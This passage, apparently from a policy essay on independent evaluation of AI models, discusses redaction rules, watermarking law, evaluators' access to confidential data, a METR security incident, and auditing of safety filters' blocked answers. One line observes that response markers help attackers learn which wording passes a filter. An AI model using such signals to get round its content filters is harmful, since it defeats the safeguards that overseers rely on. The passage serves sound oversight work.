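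Its rule on redactions is more useful here. A developer may redact its published documents to protect matters such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers therefore get something like the redaction statement that METR negotiated for its own reviews, and investigators can later ask for the original. The rule covers what the developer publishes, so it doesn't stop a contract from restricting what an evaluator may say.

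Another California law, the AI Transparency Act, extends a legal duty along the supply chain. Since August 2, 2026, large providers of image, video and audio generators have had to embed a hidden mark in their systems' output. When they license a system to another company, the contract must require that company to keep the marking function working. The law does not cover text, so the insurer's letters need no mark. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles California's law on frontier models, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

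### Trade secrets and personal data

Companies object that these terms would expose valuable secrets, which is a reasonable worry. CNA reports that AI companies fear evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals, and Charnock and colleagues point out that someone who reviews several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and structure.

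Evaluators' security can fail too. In March 2026, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server with a faulty login check. The server was open to the internet for several days, and an attacker stole a key to METR's account for public models. The researcher had no access to sensitive data. However, METR (2026) acknowledges that some sensitive model outputs were accessible in principle, though it believes the attacker did not reach them. The incident supports strict conditions on evaluators' access, but it is a weak reason to refuse access, since AI companies have also had security failures.

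The usual reply is that evaluators can see evidence in confidence. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. OpenAI kept its visitors' devices on site. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file an evaluator opens, and APIs that let evaluators test a model without receiving its weights. They consider AL2 within reach for the leading companies today.

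Confidentiality protects the secret but requires readers to trust the evaluator, as the redactions in November showed. Readers have to take less on trust when the evaluator can publish its method, the number of cases and the reason for each redaction. For example, an evaluator could report that it read 400 blocked answers, that 290 of the blocks were justified, and that it withheld the answers because they described poisons. A second evaluator with the same access could check the figure of 290, though readers could not.

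Contract terms that require markers in responses and notice of filter changes reveal few company secrets, although markers do help attackers learn which wording passes the filter. A full set of raw outputs is much more sensitive because rivals could train on it. A company could reasonably agree to provide markers and notices to every customer and limit raw outputs to evaluators under contract.

Personal data is a harder problem for audits of delivered answers. Anthropic kept customer data away from METR, which protects customers but prevents METR from checking what those customers received. The insurer is in a better position because it already holds the farmers' letters and can lawfully examine them for its own purposes. It could choose a random sample, replace the names and addresses, and give the letters to an auditor along with their request numbers. The provider would then need to give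 the same auditor only the raw outputs for those requests, instead of opening its records of every customer.
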